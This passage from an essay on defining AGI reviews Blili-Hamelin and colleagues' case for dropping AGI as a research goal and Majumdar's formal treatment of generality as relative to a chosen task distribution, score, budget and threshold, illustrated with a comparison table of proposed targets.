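If specific purposes provide most of the guidance, researchers could pursue those and drop AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recommend roughly this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, in which people wrongly assume they share a goal because they use the same word.

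Their discussion of underspecification is the most relevant to a builder. When a goal is vague, they argue, researchers can't design a good test for it, so claims about it are hard to disprove and a measurement may have little to do with what it is supposed to measure. For example, one paper claimed that a model showed evidence of "imagination" because it could link specific objects with a more general visual context, but human imagination includes a good deal more than that.

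"General" has the same problem as "intelligent". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect eight meanings of generality, such as doing a variety of tasks, accepting a variety of data, and coping with data the system didn't see in training. A system can have one of these without the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the habit of leaving the meaning unsettled "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later.

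They want the field to replace its single goal with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and to let more communities and disciplines help choose them. The field could then spread the computing power that now goes into AGI more evenly among these goals.

They consider the reply that AGI remains a good goal and only needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating several of the disagreements, and concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, partly because people usually want it to be a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the word to encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

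Later events support both sides. Hendrycks and Burnell have since published much more detailed accounts, so better definitions are possible. But Huang still announced AGI without defining it, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would have predicted. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with them that AGI is a bad goal, but propose replacing it with another single goal.

Dropping AGI as a goal has a drawback too. Early AGI researchers adopted the name because they thought the field had lost sight of breadth, and a hundred narrow goals could make it lose sight of breadth again. A funder who supports one project on translation and another on diagnosis may never pay for work on what the two have in common. But today's broad models were trained on a very specific objective, predicting the next word. A field can apparently get breadth from a narrow, measurable goal, though it would have been hard to know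 beforehand which goal would work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is a better goal than AGI, but it is even less specific. They hope that inclusive, democratic debate would settle what it means, so a builder would have to wait for the result.

### General with respect to what

Majumdar gives a mathematical reason why none of these options can avoid choosing tasks. He writes the claim that an agent is an AGI as

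$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $A$ is again the agent, $\Pi$ its performance score and $B$ its budget of resources. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, and the distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing each one. Majumdar argues that a claim that omits any of these is undefined, much as calling a town "nearer" makes no sense unless you say nearer to what.

The agent must also meet nine conditions, including the ability to use tools and to judge its own chances of success, so even this abstract definition contains a list of functions. Majumdar's condition for breadth is that the agent reaches a threshold $\theta$ on nearly all the tasks it might draw:

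$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, the agent may fail on 5 per cent of them.

Generality is relative to the distribution of tasks, so it can't be a property of the agent alone. The proof uses an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. It can pass under a distribution that always selects the first task, but the same agent fails if the distribution always selects the second.

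The same thing happens with less extreme, realistic distributions. An office assistant that succeeds at 98 per cent of clerical tasks and no cooking tasks would pass a test of clerical work but fail one in which a tenth of the tasks were cooking. A judge could try to avoid choosing a distribution by requiring success under every possible one, but the agent would then have to succeed at every task, because one of those distributions consists only of its worst task.

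Majumdar goes too far in saying that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. His theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. If the assistant fails at 2 per cent of tasks and the standard permits 5, making it fail the standard requires replacing more than 3 per cent of the mix. A verdict is therefore reasonably stable if the failure rate is some distance from the limit.

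He also argues that no computer program could always tell from an agent's code whether the agent is an AGI. A judge can still test an agent without reading its code. If it succeeds at all 300 tasks drawn at random, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at no more than about 1 per cent of the tasks she was drawing from. But someone must choose $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mu$ before she can draw the tasks.

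The table shows how much of this each target supplies.

| Target | Tasks | Weight of each task | Score | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human mind | Whatever humans can do | Not stated | Human level | Not stated |
| Employment test | Jobs on a list | Each job counts once | Acceptable work | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Not stated | Better than humans | Not stated |
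| Universal intelligence | All computable environments | Greater if simpler | Expected reward | Unlimited |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A range to be stated | Set by the evaluator | Skill for a given amount of knowledge and practice | Practice is counted |
| SAI | Human tasks and other useful ones | Not stated | Speed of learning | "Realistic", but not specified |

Universal intelligence is the most completely specified alternative and the only one that nobody can compute. Its weights $2^{-K(e)}$ play the same role as Majumdar's $\mu$, so it also depends on a choice about which tasks matter, in this case a preference for simplicity. Dropping AGI as a target doesn't avoid the choice either, because a laboratory with twenty specific goals still weights them when it decides how much money to give each.

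Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error. That is true of the term "AGI" on its own, but anyone who specifies the four missing items can make a meaningful prediction.

Someone who wants to keep the human mind as a target can also specify them. One way is to ask a thousand adults to record what they are doing at random moments over a year, and to draw the tasks from those records. This would give a definite $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mu$ based on human life rather than on a psychologist's or an economist's idea of it. But it would give a lot of weight to finding lost keys and almost none to comforting a friend at a funeral, because the weights would reflect how often people do each task. Whoever sets the target would have to decide whether to adjust them by hand.
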